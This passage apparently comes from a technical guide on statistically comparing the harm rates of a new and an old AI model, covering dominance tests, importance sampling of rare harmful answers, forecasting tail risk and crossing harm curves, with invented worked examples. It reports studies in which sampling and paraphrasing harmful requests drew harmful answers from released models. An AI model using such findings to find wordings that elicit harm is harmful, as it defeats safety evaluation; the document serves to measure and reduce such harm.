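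The regulator should set this limit before anyone scores the outputs, because a developer who had already seen B's scores would have a reason to stop at level 3. If there is no regulator, someone who doesn't depend on the model's release should choose the limit and record it with the test plan. If the required limit is level 4 and the data reach only level 3, the developer can report the restricted result, but the model has not met the requirement.

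### Fitting the closest pair of curves that touch

Requiring the smallest t statistic to exceed 1.645 is often too strict. If the true curves touch at a single level, the t statistic at that level exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. In a small sample, however, the t statistic at another level may fall below 1.645 by chance, and the test then fails to establish dominance. This lowers the actual false-alarm rate below 5% and also reduces the test's power.

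A bootstrap can correct this by estimating how the smallest t itself varies, but it must sample from two distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis. Davidson and Duclos find such a pair using empirical likelihood. The evaluator assigns a probability to every observed output and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood. Without further conditions, the likelihood is highest when each of a model's n outputs has probability 1/n. The evaluator then requires the two curves to meet at some level h and finds the probabilities that keep the likelihood as high as possible.

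For first-order dominance and independent samples, the solution gives both models the same exceedance probability at h, equal to the share of all pooled outputs that reach h. At level 4, 15 of the 20,000 outputs from A and the old model are critical, or 0.075%. Giving both models this rate means counting each of the old model's ten critical outputs as 0.75 of an output and each of A's five as 1.5. The weights of the other outputs barely change.

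The empirical likelihood ratio measures how much the requirement costs:

LR(h) = 2 × (highest log-likelihood without the requirement − highest log-likelihood with it).

The evaluator computes LR(h) at every level in the range. The smallest value corresponds to the pair of touching curves closest to the data. For A over the whole scale, the smallest value is 1.70, at level 4. Its square root, 1.30, is almost the same as the t value of 1.29. Davidson and Duclos proved that the two statistics agree in large samples when the true curves meet at h, and found them very close in small samples too. The easier t statistic is therefore good enough for the test, and the likelihood method is useful mainly because it supplies the weights for the bootstrap.

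The procedure has six steps:

1. Check that the new model is better at every level in the range in the original sample. If it isn't, stop without declaring dominance.
2. Compute t at each level and find the level with the smallest value.
3. Reweight the outputs so that the two curves meet at that level. If the reweighted curves cross somewhere else, repeat this step at the level with the largest violation.
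4. Draw new samples of the original sizes, using the weights as probabilities.
5. Compute the smallest t in the new samples. Record it as zero if the new model is not better throughout the range.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several hundred times or more. The p-value is the share of these results that exceed the original statistic.

This bootstrap simulates a new model that is better at all levels but one, whereas the bootstraps used to test the null of dominance simulate two equally harmful models. For A the result would change little, because levels 1 to 3 all have t values above 3 and would rarely produce the smallest t value. The bootstrap matters more on a scale with many levels, or when several gaps are about equally uncertain.

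The method fails if the new model has no outputs at the top level of the range, because no set of weights can raise its rate there to match the old model's. A very safe model may well produce no critical harms in a test, so the evaluator should be ready to use the exact test at that level.

A follow-up to Davidson and Duclos extends the method to paired samples and to second-order dominance, which requires finding the weights numerically. In a paired design, the evaluator reweights and resamples whole prompts. With one output per prompt from each model, let b be the number of prompts on which only the old model reaches level h, and c the number on which only the new model does. The reweighting gives these two groups equal total probability and leaves the weights of the other prompts unchanged. If the models differ on few of the prompts, the t statistic is close to (b − c)/√(b + c), the signed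 square root of McNemar's statistic. For such data, the minimum t test amounts to running a one-sided McNemar test at every level and requiring all of them to pass.

### How the tests perform in simulations

Davidson and Duclos simulated two continuous distributions that touched only at the midpoint of the scale. One dominated everywhere else in the tested range, which left out the bottom and top tenths of the scale. Because the distributions touched, a 5% test should have declared dominance about 5% of the time. The table shows how often the ordinary test, with its critical value of 1.645, and the bootstrap test declared dominance in 10,000 trials.

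| Observations in the two samples | Ordinary test | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 19 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 64 and 43 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 128 and 91 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 and 187 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 512 and 379 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 1,024 and 763 | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The bootstrap test is accurate once the two samples have at least 128 and 91 observations. The ordinary test is still slightly too conservative with 4,096 and 3,067 observations, where its rejection rate is 4.4%. Both tests are more conservative when the curves touch at two points, though the bootstrap less so.

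To measure power, Davidson and Duclos changed the second distribution so that it truly dominated throughout the range. In one case, the gap between the curves was at least 7.6 percentage points at every level tested. With samples of 64 and 43, the bootstrap test detected this dominance in just over 14% of trials, and the ordinary test in only slightly more than 5%.

In a harder case, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points at one end of the range. With 128 observations in the larger sample, the ordinary test declared dominance less than 5% of the time, even though dominance held. The bootstrap test did better but needed between 256 and 512 observations to match the 14% detection rate it had reached with 64 in the easier case. The follow-up paper found the same pattern for second-order dominance. Neither test had much power in small samples, but the bootstrap test had clearly more in larger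 ones.

These sample sizes don't carry over to rare harms. The simulated curves touched at the median, so half the observations lay on each side of the critical point. With a critical-harm rate of 0.1%, a sample of 128 outputs would contain no critical harm about 88% of the time. The simulations support using the bootstrap at levels with plenty of cases. The bootstrap may improve less on the ordinary test when the scale has only a few levels, because a small t is then less likely to occur by chance at the wrong level. When Davidson and Duclos grouped their data into a small number of values, the ordinary test was slightly less conservative.

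### Repeated prompts and missing scores

The t values for New A assume independent outputs. Elias and Tabri (2024), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data*, adapt the test to surveys that sample people in groups, which resembles taking many outputs from the same prompt. They divide the likelihood ratio at each level by the design effect for the gap at that level. The likelihood ratio is close to t², so this is about the same as dividing t by the square root of the design effect. New A's result at level 3 would hold for a design effect of up to about 3.7. A larger one would reduce its t value from 3.2 to below 1.645.

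These tests can also handle missing data. One application used an Australian household survey in which about a third of the sampled households never responded and another 8% dropped out after the first year. The most cautious approach fills every gap with the value least favourable to the claim of dominance. If the test still establishes dominance, the missing data can't explain the result.

The same approach works for outputs that a judge refuses or fails to score. The evaluator counts the new model's unscored outputs as harmful at every level and the old model's as harmless. Suppose the judge found 60 serious or critical harms among A's 10,000 outputs but left another 20 (0.2%) unscored. Counting those 20 as serious reduces t at level 3 from 3.2 to 1.5, so the evaluator can no longer establish dominance there.

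For the Australian incomes, assuming nothing about the missing cases left too much uncertainty to compare the two years. Elias and Tabri therefore recommend repeating the test under a series of stronger assumptions, for example, that the missing cases differ from the observed ones by no more than a stated amount. Readers can then see how strong the assumptions must be for the claim to hold. An evaluator of AI models can usually do better by having people score the missing outputs.

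### Checking the results as they arrive

All these tests assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. A developer who checks the results after every thousand outputs and stops as soon as the test passes is more likely to get a false pass. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that remain valid however often the evaluator looks at the data.

Imagine one gambler for each severity level, each starting with $1. In every round the evaluator draws one output from each model. The gambler at level h stakes a fraction λ of their money on the old model being the only one to reach that level. If only the old model does, the gambler gains the stake. If only the new model does, the gambler loses it, and otherwise nothing happens. In symbols, each round multiplies the gambler's money by

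1 + λ × [1(H_old ≥ h) − 1(H_new ≥ h)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.

If the new model is no better at level h, the bet is at best fair, and this gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator declares dominance once every gambler in the range has at least $20 at the same time. As with the minimum t test, the poorest gambler determines the result, and the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however many levels there are.

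Arnold and colleagues proved that, on a scale with finitely many levels, this test will eventually establish dominance if the new model is strictly better at every level. No other valid test of this type accumulates evidence faster in the long run, but they warn that this one can be very conservative in practice. For continuous scores, they too require a range fixed in advance and a minimum gap between the curves throughout that range.

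Being able to stop at any time requires more data. For A over levels 1 to 3, the slowest gambler is the one at level 3, who would typically need about 5,900 rounds to reach $20 even with the best possible stakes. The ordinary minimum t test has roughly an even chance of passing at level 3 with 2,700 outputs per model. A developer who can generate and score outputs cheaply may find the extra data worthwhile, particularly if a clearly safer model could finish testing early.

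## Power when severe harm is rare

A dominance claim is hardest to check at the top of the severity scale, where each model produces few cases. Evaluators can choose a test that is more sensitive there, or sample in a way that produces severe cases more often. Some also extrapolate beyond what they have observed, which requires stronger assumptions.

### Why the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses rare harms

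The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the largest rise in the new model's exceedance curve over the old one's with a single threshold for the whole scale. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the tabulated critical value of 1.224 corresponds to a rise of 1.224/√5,000 = 0.0173. For New B, the bootstrap lowers this to roughly 0.006. New B doubles the rate of critical harm from 0.001 to 0.002, but the rate would have to increase about sevenfold for the bootstrap test to reject dominance from critical harm alone, and about eighteenfold with the tabulated value.

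A comparison at level 4 alone is much more sensitive than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The standard error of the gap there is 0.00055, so t is about 1.8, above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645. This comparison would need about 8,100 outputs per model for a 50% chance of detecting the doubling. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 400,000 with the bootstrap and 3 million with the tabulated value.

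Selective recentring, which detected B's violation, doesn't help with a new model that doubles critical harm and matches the old model everywhere else. Because the models match at level 1, chance gaps there could cause a false alarm, so the critical value usually stays near 0.5 and the test misses the scaled gap of 0.07 at level 4.

### Weighting each level by its variance

A variance-weighted test divides the gap at each level by its standard deviation before looking for the largest one:

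W = √(nm/(n + m)) × the largest value, over all h, of [P̂(H_new ≥ h) − P̂(H_old ≥ h)] / √(p̂(h)(1 − p̂(h))),

where p̂(h) is the share of all outputs, from both models together, that reach h. Every level is now measured in standard errors. B's gap at level 4 becomes 1.8 instead of 0.07.

The critical value is about 2.2 because the test again checks for a violation at any of four levels. The table shows how large a rise each test needs to reject dominance with 10,000 outputs per model, if the models are equally harmful at the other levels.

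| Severity level | Old model's rate | Rise needed, unweighted (bootstrap) | Rise needed, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.7 points | 0.95 points |
| 2 | 4% | 0.7 points | 0.63 points |
| 3 | 1% | 0.7 points | 0.33 points |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.7 points | 0.13 points |

The weighted test is five times as sensitive at level 4 and somewhat less sensitive at level 1. It would still not reject dominance for B if the samples matched the true probabilities, because B's rise is only 0.10 points. With about 14,500 outputs per model, it would have a 50% chance of rejecting it. For New C, whose violation is at level 1, the p-value rises from about 0.01 to about 0.04.

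Economists have used weighted versions of McFadden's statistic since at least 2006, when Horvath, Kokoszka and Zitikis published *Testing for stochastic dominance using the weighted McFadden-type statistic*. In *Tests for First-Order Stochastic Dominance*, Ledwina and Wyłupek compared the power of weighted and unweighted tests in simulations with 5,000 observations from each distribution and a 1% significance level. For one violation near the centre of the distributions, the unweighted test had 86% power and the weighted test 67%. In four cases with the violation in one tail, the unweighted test's power was 50%, 20%, 13% and 0.1%, while the weighted test's was between 66% and 69%.

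The weighted test's power is steady partly by design, because Ledwina and Wyłupek chose the distributions so that a close relative of that test would have 65% to 70% power. They did not choose the distributions to make the unweighted test's power collapse. On the Canadian after-tax incomes mentioned earlier, the weighted test did worse than the unweighted test, with a p-value of 0.024 against 0.005.

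On a continuous scale, the weighted test must allow for chance gaps at thousands of levels. Its 1% critical value in these simulations was 3.66, compared with 2.33 for a test at a single level chosen in advance. With a four-level scale, it is only about 2.8, so an evaluator who uses a few well-defined severity levels gets the extra sensitivity in the tail with a smaller increase in the critical value.

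A theoretical result favours weighting more than the simulations do. Inglot, Ledwina and Ćmiel (2018), in *Intermediate efficiency in nonparametric testing problems*, compared the tests by how many times larger the unweighted test's sample must be to match the weighted test's power. In the invented example, this ratio is about 28 for B (400,000 divided by 14,500). They proved that the ratio is at least 1 for a very large class of violations, provided the range of levels suits the weights. But the proof concerns a limit in which the sample grows while the violation and the significance level both shrink towards zero. At a fixed significance level such as 1% or 5%, the unweighted test can still be more powerful against violations in the centre of the distribution.

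Weighting also works well with the contact-set method, and Beare and Clarke point to a 2024 test by Zhuang, Wang and Chen that combines the two. For B, such a test could drop levels 1 to 3, where B is clearly safer, and the critical value would fall from 2.2 to 1.645. B's statistic of 1.8 would then be large enough to reject dominance.

### Exact tests for small counts

Critical values such as 2.2 rely on a normal approximation, which overstates the evidence when counts are small, as it did for the minimum t test. Suppose the new model produces five critical harms and the old model none. The weighted gap is √5 = 2.24, just enough to reject dominance. If the models were equally harmful, though, all five harms would come from the new model one time in 32, or 3.1%. An evaluator who splits a 5% risk of false alarms among four levels can allow only 1.25% at each, so rejecting dominance would take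 seven harms against none.

If level 4 were the only level tested, B's 20 critical harms against the old model's 10 would be just significant at the 5% level, with an exact p-value of 4.9%. If the evaluator is looking for a violation at any of the four levels, at least 22 of the 30 critical harms would have to come from B.

Confidence intervals for rare harms should also be exact. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. For 10 critical harms in 10,000 outputs, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, and for 20 it runs from 0.12% to 0.31%.

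These calculations also assume that harms are independent, but harms in repeated answers to the same prompt are not. In a paired design, the evaluator can instead repeatedly swap the two models' labels on all the answers to randomly chosen prompts, and count how often the gap is at least as large as in the real data. This method keeps each prompt's answers together and doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

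### Rare harmful answers in five released models

Evaluations that take one answer per prompt can miss most of the prompts on which a model sometimes causes harm. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. They took the greedy answer to each request, produced by always choosing the most probable next token (the unit of text a model generates). Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities.

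| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave five harmful greedy answers. After 10,000 samples, the shares of requests that got a harmful answer differed by ten percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors even without accounting for both models receiving the same requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

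The last column counts requests, not answers, so a model could look worse in it and still cause less harm to users who ask once.

The column is also very sensitive to judge errors. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would count 63% of perfectly safe requests as harmful. The judges discussed earlier made mistakes far more often. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible, so some of the increase in the table could be due to judge error.

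Broadwater's results under repeated sampling follow the same pattern. On about 90 prompts, models that scored similarly on three answers per prompt, at temperature 0, could have substantially different failure rates when sampled more often.

### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and most of them are harmless. Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a rare event from a distribution in which the event is common. The evaluator draws k outputs from a more harm-prone distribution q, called the proposal, instead of from the tested model's distribution p. Each harmful output then counts in proportion to how likely the tested model was to produce it:

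estimated harm probability = (1/k) × the sum over all k draws of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1(x is harmful).

Suppose the tested model produces critical harm on 0.1% of outputs and the proposal does so on 50%. If every harmful output is 500 times as likely under the proposal, each harmful output gets a weight of 0.002. About 250 of 500 draws from the proposal are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/500 = 0.001, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 4% of the true rate, compared with about 32% for 10,000 ordinary samples.

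In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller because the weights vary from output to output. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy. They could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including such a harm. They also applied the method to flattery and invented facts, using 20 ordinary questions for each, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behaviour was rarest.

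The proposal must be able to produce every output that the tested model can produce, or some harms will never appear. In practice it also has to produce them reasonably often. Suppose a tenth of the model's critical harms are of a kind that the proposal generates only once in a million draws. Then 99.95% of evaluations with 500 draws would miss that kind and give an estimate of about 0.0009 instead of 0.001, with a misleadingly small standard error. The estimate would still be right on average, because the remaining evaluations would give about 0.2, since one draw of that kind has a weight of 100.

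The best proposal distribution would generate only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the tested model generates them. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to search for the closest available one. Their approach requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. They tested it on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, and left agents and longer conversations to future work.

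They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, so a measured probability of 1 in 10,000 rests on about one harmful answer. They also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for moderately rare harms, but weaker evidence for rarer ones.

Each of the two models needs a suitable proposal, because a poor one for the new model could miss some of its harms and make it look safer than it is. The harmful outputs now have unequal weights, so the exact test no longer applies and the evaluator has to compute standard errors from the weighted values. Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, so the evaluator still needs a large set of them.

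Those differences can span several orders of magnitude even between prompts with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of harm rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst paraphrase. In a subset of 100 requests, 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 tries.

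An evaluator who has harm probabilities for enough prompts can estimate the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. When 1% of the tested prompts exceed τ, the chance for 100 new prompts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues found this formula reliable when they used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. If none of the tested prompts exceeds τ, the estimated risk is zero.

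### Extrapolating beyond the data

Evaluators can use extreme value theory to estimate risks higher than any in the sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three known distributions. An evaluator who knows which distribution applies can use the highest observed values to predict still higher ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to the riskiest prompts that a model would meet after release. Their method has four steps:

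1. Estimate the probability p that the model responds harmfully to each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest harm probability among n prompts.

The straight line means each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the line predicts a harm probability of at least 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for one in 100,000.

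Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 requests for information about 19 dangerous substances to predict the risk of the riskiest request in the full set of 10,000 to 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some missed by far more than a factor of ten. Their method, which fitted a curve to the ten riskiest requests in the sample, predicted too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

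Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers was too expensive. A smaller test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in three of four cases the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's harm probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could improve the inputs to such forecasts.

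The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption. It also assumes that the ten riskiest test prompts already follow the straight line and that the line continues. Jones and colleagues justify the line partly by analogy with how models improve during training, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. They tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the data and gave no uncertainty estimates. A model that answers billions of prompts could require a much longer extrapolation.

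Small errors matter a great deal in judging which of two extrapolated curves is lower. The next table adds an invented new model to the example above. Its first two rows are observed and its last two are extrapolated.

| Share of prompts | Old model: harm probability at least | New model: harm probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
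| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 3.8% |

The new model is safer in both observed rows, but the extrapolated curves cross. If the new model's second figure were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 32,000, the predictions would fall to 0.07% and 1.1%, and it would be safer in every row. A threefold change in one estimate reverses the conclusion, and forecasts of this kind are often wrong by more than a factor of ten.

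Extrapolating from mild harms to severe ones is riskier still, because the levels on a harm scale need not follow any mathematical law. The old model's rate falls from 4% for moderate harm to 1% for serious harm, and B's falls from 2% to 0.6%. If each rate fell by the same proportion again, critical harm would occur on 0.25% of the old model's outputs and 0.18% of B's. B would then appear to dominate at every level, but its true rate of critical harm is 0.2%, twice the old model's 0.1%.

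A significant difference at an observed level depends on the sampling and scoring, both of which the evaluator can check. An extrapolated difference also depends on the shape of a curve where there are no data. Extrapolation seems to get around the result that no test can establish dominance over a whole continuous scale because it assumes away the very rare, very severe harms that the data could not have revealed. A developer can report an extrapolated tail as a forecast, with its assumptions and the results of fitting other curves, but should claim dominance only up to the highest level the test has covered.

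Forecasts are more useful for deciding where to test next. If the fitted curves cross at one prompt in 10,000, the developer can collect several times 10,000 prompts before release and check whether the crossing is real.

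## When the two harm curves cross

Two estimated harm curves can cross because each model really is safer over part of the scale, or because of sampling noise. A true crossing rules out first-order dominance, but the new model may still dominate at second order.

### True and accidental crossings

New A is safer than the old model at every level, and critical harm is where its sample curve is most likely to end up on the wrong side by accident. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the evaluator expects 5 critical harms from A and 10 from the old model. Both counts vary from sample to sample, approximately as Poisson variables with those means. The probability that A's count equals or exceeds the old model's is

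P(A ≥ old) = the sum over all k of P(old = k) × P(A ≥ k) = 12.0%,

or about one in eight. A has strictly more critical harms in 7.4% of samples, so that the curves cross, and the counts tie in another 4.5%. With 100,000 outputs per model, the probability of a tie or a crossing falls to about one in 50,000.

Chance can also hide a true crossing. New B produces critical harms at twice the old model's rate, but in about 4% of samples of 10,000 it produces no more of them than the old model. In those samples, B's curve is nowhere above the old model's.

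True crossings occur in practice. *A Toolkit for the Study of Treatment-Effect Discontinuities* (Baldi Antognini and Verme, 2026) collects examples from evaluations of social programmes. In Connecticut, a welfare reform raised earnings at the bottom of the distribution by rewarding work and lowered them at the top by limiting benefits, but neither change was visible in the average effect.

On a continuous scale, the number of crossings in the sample is a poor guide to the true number. Nair, Shepp and Klass (1986), in *On the Number of Crossings of Empirical Distribution Functions*, proved that each true crossing produces a random number of sample crossings, even in very large samples. The number depends on how densely each model's scores lie around the true crossing. With samples of equal size, the sample curves cross back at least once about 25% of the time if one model has twice as many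 scores there as the other, and about 64% of the time if the ratio is only 5 to 4. Three sample crossings close together may therefore reflect a single true crossing.

### Why several crossings are harder than one

After the first true crossing, further crossings don't change the conclusion about first-order dominance. They make the violation harder to find, because it may lie in a short stretch of the harm scale between two regions where the new model is better.

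Suppose a variant of A produces serious or critical harm on 1.2% of outputs instead of 0.6%, with its other exceedance probabilities unchanged. It is better than the old model at levels 1, 2 and 4, but slightly worse at level 3, where the old model's rate is 1%. Its mean harm score is also lower than the old model's. An evaluator who checked only the mean, the rate of any harm and the rate of critical harm would see improvement on all three and miss the increase at level 3.

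The gap at level 3 is 0.2 percentage points, which is 1.4 standard errors with 10,000 outputs per model. A test that checks each of the four levels for a violation, with a threshold of 2.24 standard errors, would detect this gap only about one time in five.

### Estimating where the curves cross

On a five-point scale, the evaluator only needs to know which two levels the crossing lies between. New B's curve crosses the old model's between levels 3 and 4, and New C's crosses it between levels 1 and 2. When harm is measured on a continuous scale, such as money lost, the evaluator can estimate the crossing point itself.

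Baldi Antognini and Verme sort all the scores from both samples and look for neighbouring scores between which the gap changes sign. The midpoint is the estimate. They advise against smoothing the curves first, because smoothing can shift the crossing. For large samples, they take the standard error from Hawkins and Kochar (1991), in *Inference for the Crossing Point of Two Continuous CDF's*:

standard error of the crossing point ≈ √[(1/n + 1/m) × p(1 − p)] / |slope|,

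where n and m are the sample sizes, p is the probability of reaching the crossing point, and the slope is the rate at which the gap changes there. The numerator is the standard error of the gap. If the curves separate slowly, a small error in the gap becomes a large error in the location.

Suppose the curves cross at a loss that 1% of outputs reach, and the evaluator has 10,000 outputs from each model. The gap between the curves then has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If the gap changes by 0.1 points for every $1,000 of loss, the crossing point has a standard error of $1,400. If the gap changes by only 0.01 points, the standard error is $14,000. The formula fails if the gap's slope at the crossing is zero. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues note the same problem for their own method, which assumes a single crossing.

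Baldi Antognini and Verme tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. With 500 observations in each group, it detected a steep crossing 94% of the time but a crossing about 3.5 times flatter only 22%. Even with 8,000 per group, it detected the flatter crossing only 86% of the time. When one distribution dominated, the procedure reported a false crossing in 14% of datasets with 500 observations per group and in almost none with 2,000.

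The last result doesn't apply to rare harms, because the simulations ignored crossings in the top or bottom 5% of the distribution. A's accidental crossings are almost all in the far tail, and they occur 7% of the time even with 10,000 outputs. B's true crossing is also in the far tail, among fewer than 1% of outputs, so a search with the same cutoff would always miss it.

If an evaluator splits the scale at the estimated crossing and tests each side separately, the tests will be overconfident unless they account for the fact that the true crossing could lie on either side of the estimate. *Crossing points in survival analysis sensitively depend on system conditions* (2018) warns against treating the crossing point as known in medical studies that compare how long patients survive.

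### Reporting where each model is better

Reporting the ranges where the data clearly favour one model is usually more useful than reporting a crossing point. This requires intervals that hold at all levels at once. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, point out that running separate 5% tests at many quantiles of two identical distributions can give a 30% chance of finding at least one false difference.

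The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can provide such intervals. The evaluator declares a difference at every level where the gap exceeds the usual critical value, and the chance of any false declaration stays below 5%. But this method is as insensitive in the tail as the test. In an example from Goldman and Kaplan, the null hypothesis is that all values lie between 0 and 1, and the test doesn't reject it at the 10% level even when 500 of 200,000 observations exceed one million. Their alternative is equally sensitive along the whole scale, but it assumes independent observations and is conservative when scores tie.

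On a four-level scale, the evaluator can use wider intervals. Intervals of 2.5 standard errors on each side have at least a 95% chance of containing all four true gaps. The table assumes samples that match the true probabilities. It gives the old model's rate minus the new model's in percentage points, so positive numbers favour the new model.

| Severity level | B, 10,000 outputs | B, 100,000 outputs | C, 10,000 outputs | C, 100,000 outputs |
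|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 to 4.96 | 3.70 to 4.30 | −2.08 to 0.08 | −1.34 to −0.66 |
| 2 | 1.40 to 2.60 | 1.81 to 2.19 | 0.35 to 1.65 | 0.79 to 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.09 to 0.71 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.71 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.24 to 0.04 | −0.14 to −0.06 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

With 10,000 outputs, the developer can say that B is better at levels 1 to 3, but the data do not show which model is better at level 4. With 100,000, the developer must say that B is worse at level 4. Because the intervals are jointly valid, the evaluator may choose both ends of a range of levels after seeing the data, which the minimum t test for restricted dominance does not allow. At level 4, 10,000 outputs are too few for these approximate intervals to be accurate, so exact intervals are preferable.

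Goldman and Kaplan also describe a stepdown procedure, which lowers the threshold after each clear result. A simple version tests the four levels from strongest evidence to weakest, with thresholds of 2.50, 2.39, 2.24 and 1.96 standard errors. With 10,000 outputs, C's gaps at levels 2 and 3 are 3.9 and 3.2 standard errors, which exceed the first two thresholds. The gap at level 1 is 2.31 standard errors, which exceeds the third, so the evaluator can report that C is worse at that level, while level 4 remains undecided.

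For continuous scores, *A General Theory of Nonparametric Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, recommends plotting the difference between the two curves inside a band that covers the whole curve. The plot shows whether an advantage holds across the whole scale or only part of it.

### Second-order dominance when the curves cross

C does worse than the old model at level 1 and better at the other three, so neither model dominates at first order. Second-order dominance can settle the comparison because it adds up the differences from the most severe level down. Over levels 4, 3 and 2, C leads by a total of 0.0145. Its extra minor harms reduce that lead by 0.010, so C still passes. It would pass until its rate of any harm rose from 11% to 11.45%.

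Causing fewer severe harms can compensate for causing more mild ones, but not the reverse. B fails at the top threshold because it causes more critical harms, and it would fail there even if it caused no minor, moderate or serious harms.

When the curves cross only once and the new model is better at the top, the evaluator only needs to compare the means. The new model's lead in expected excess grows from the top down to the crossing and shrinks below it. If the lead turns negative, it stays negative down to the bottom, where it equals the difference in means. With several crossings, comparing the means is not enough. The variant of A has a lower mean and fewer critical harms than the old model, but its expected excess over 2 is 0.0125, compared with the old model's 0.011, so it does not dominate at second order.

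Showing from data that C dominates still takes a large sample. With 10,000 outputs per model, the improvements over thresholds 0 to 3 are 0.7, 4.2, 3.2 and 1.3 standard errors, so two of the four are below the 1.645 that the minimum t test requires. With 100,000 outputs per model, they are 2.1, 13.1, 10.0 and 4.1, so all four pass in a sample that matches the true probabilities. The test would show dominance in about two thirds of random samples of that size.

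C's result also depends on the distances between severity levels. Let s₁ be the distance from no harm to minor harm, s₂ the distance from minor to moderate, and so on. C dominates at second order if

0.010 × s₁ ≤ 0.010 × s₂ + 0.004 × s₃ + 0.0005 × s₄.

If the last three distances are equal, C passes as long as the first is no more than 1.45 times as large, which is why doubling the first reversed the earlier result. The developer should report this limit so that readers who consider the first minor harm an especially large step can see that the claim does not hold for them. On the tenfold damage scale, the condition holds easily, with 0.01 on the left and 0.90 on the right. Changing the spacing does not help B, because changing the distance between serious and critical harm multiplies both models' excess over level 3 by the same factor.

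Economists have developed still weaker relations for curves that cross. *A Nonparametric Test of mth-degree Inverse Stochastic Dominance* (Jiang, Sun and Hu, 2023) tests a family of them based on repeatedly summing quantiles, with versions that emphasise either end of the distribution. These relations gave a fairly complete ranking of British income distributions from 1995 to 2010. A version for harm scores would have to start from the worst outputs, where B is worse, so it could not rank B above the old model either.

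### Tail averages

The tail average (CVaR) for the worst 5% of outputs is called CVaR95. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* notes that second-order dominance can be stated in terms of either exceedance probabilities or quantiles, and the tail average connects the two. For the worst share u,

tail average = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + E[max(H − t, 0)] / u.

The best threshold is the score at the edge of the worst share. For the old model's worst 5%, that score is 1, so the tail average is 1 + 0.051/0.05 = 2.02. If the new model's expected excess is no larger than the old model's at every threshold, its tail average is also no larger for every share.

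| Share of outputs | Old | New A | New B | New C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the mean) | 0.151 | 0.1145 | 0.088 | 0.1465 |
| Worst 5% | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.73 |
| Worst 1% | 3.10 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
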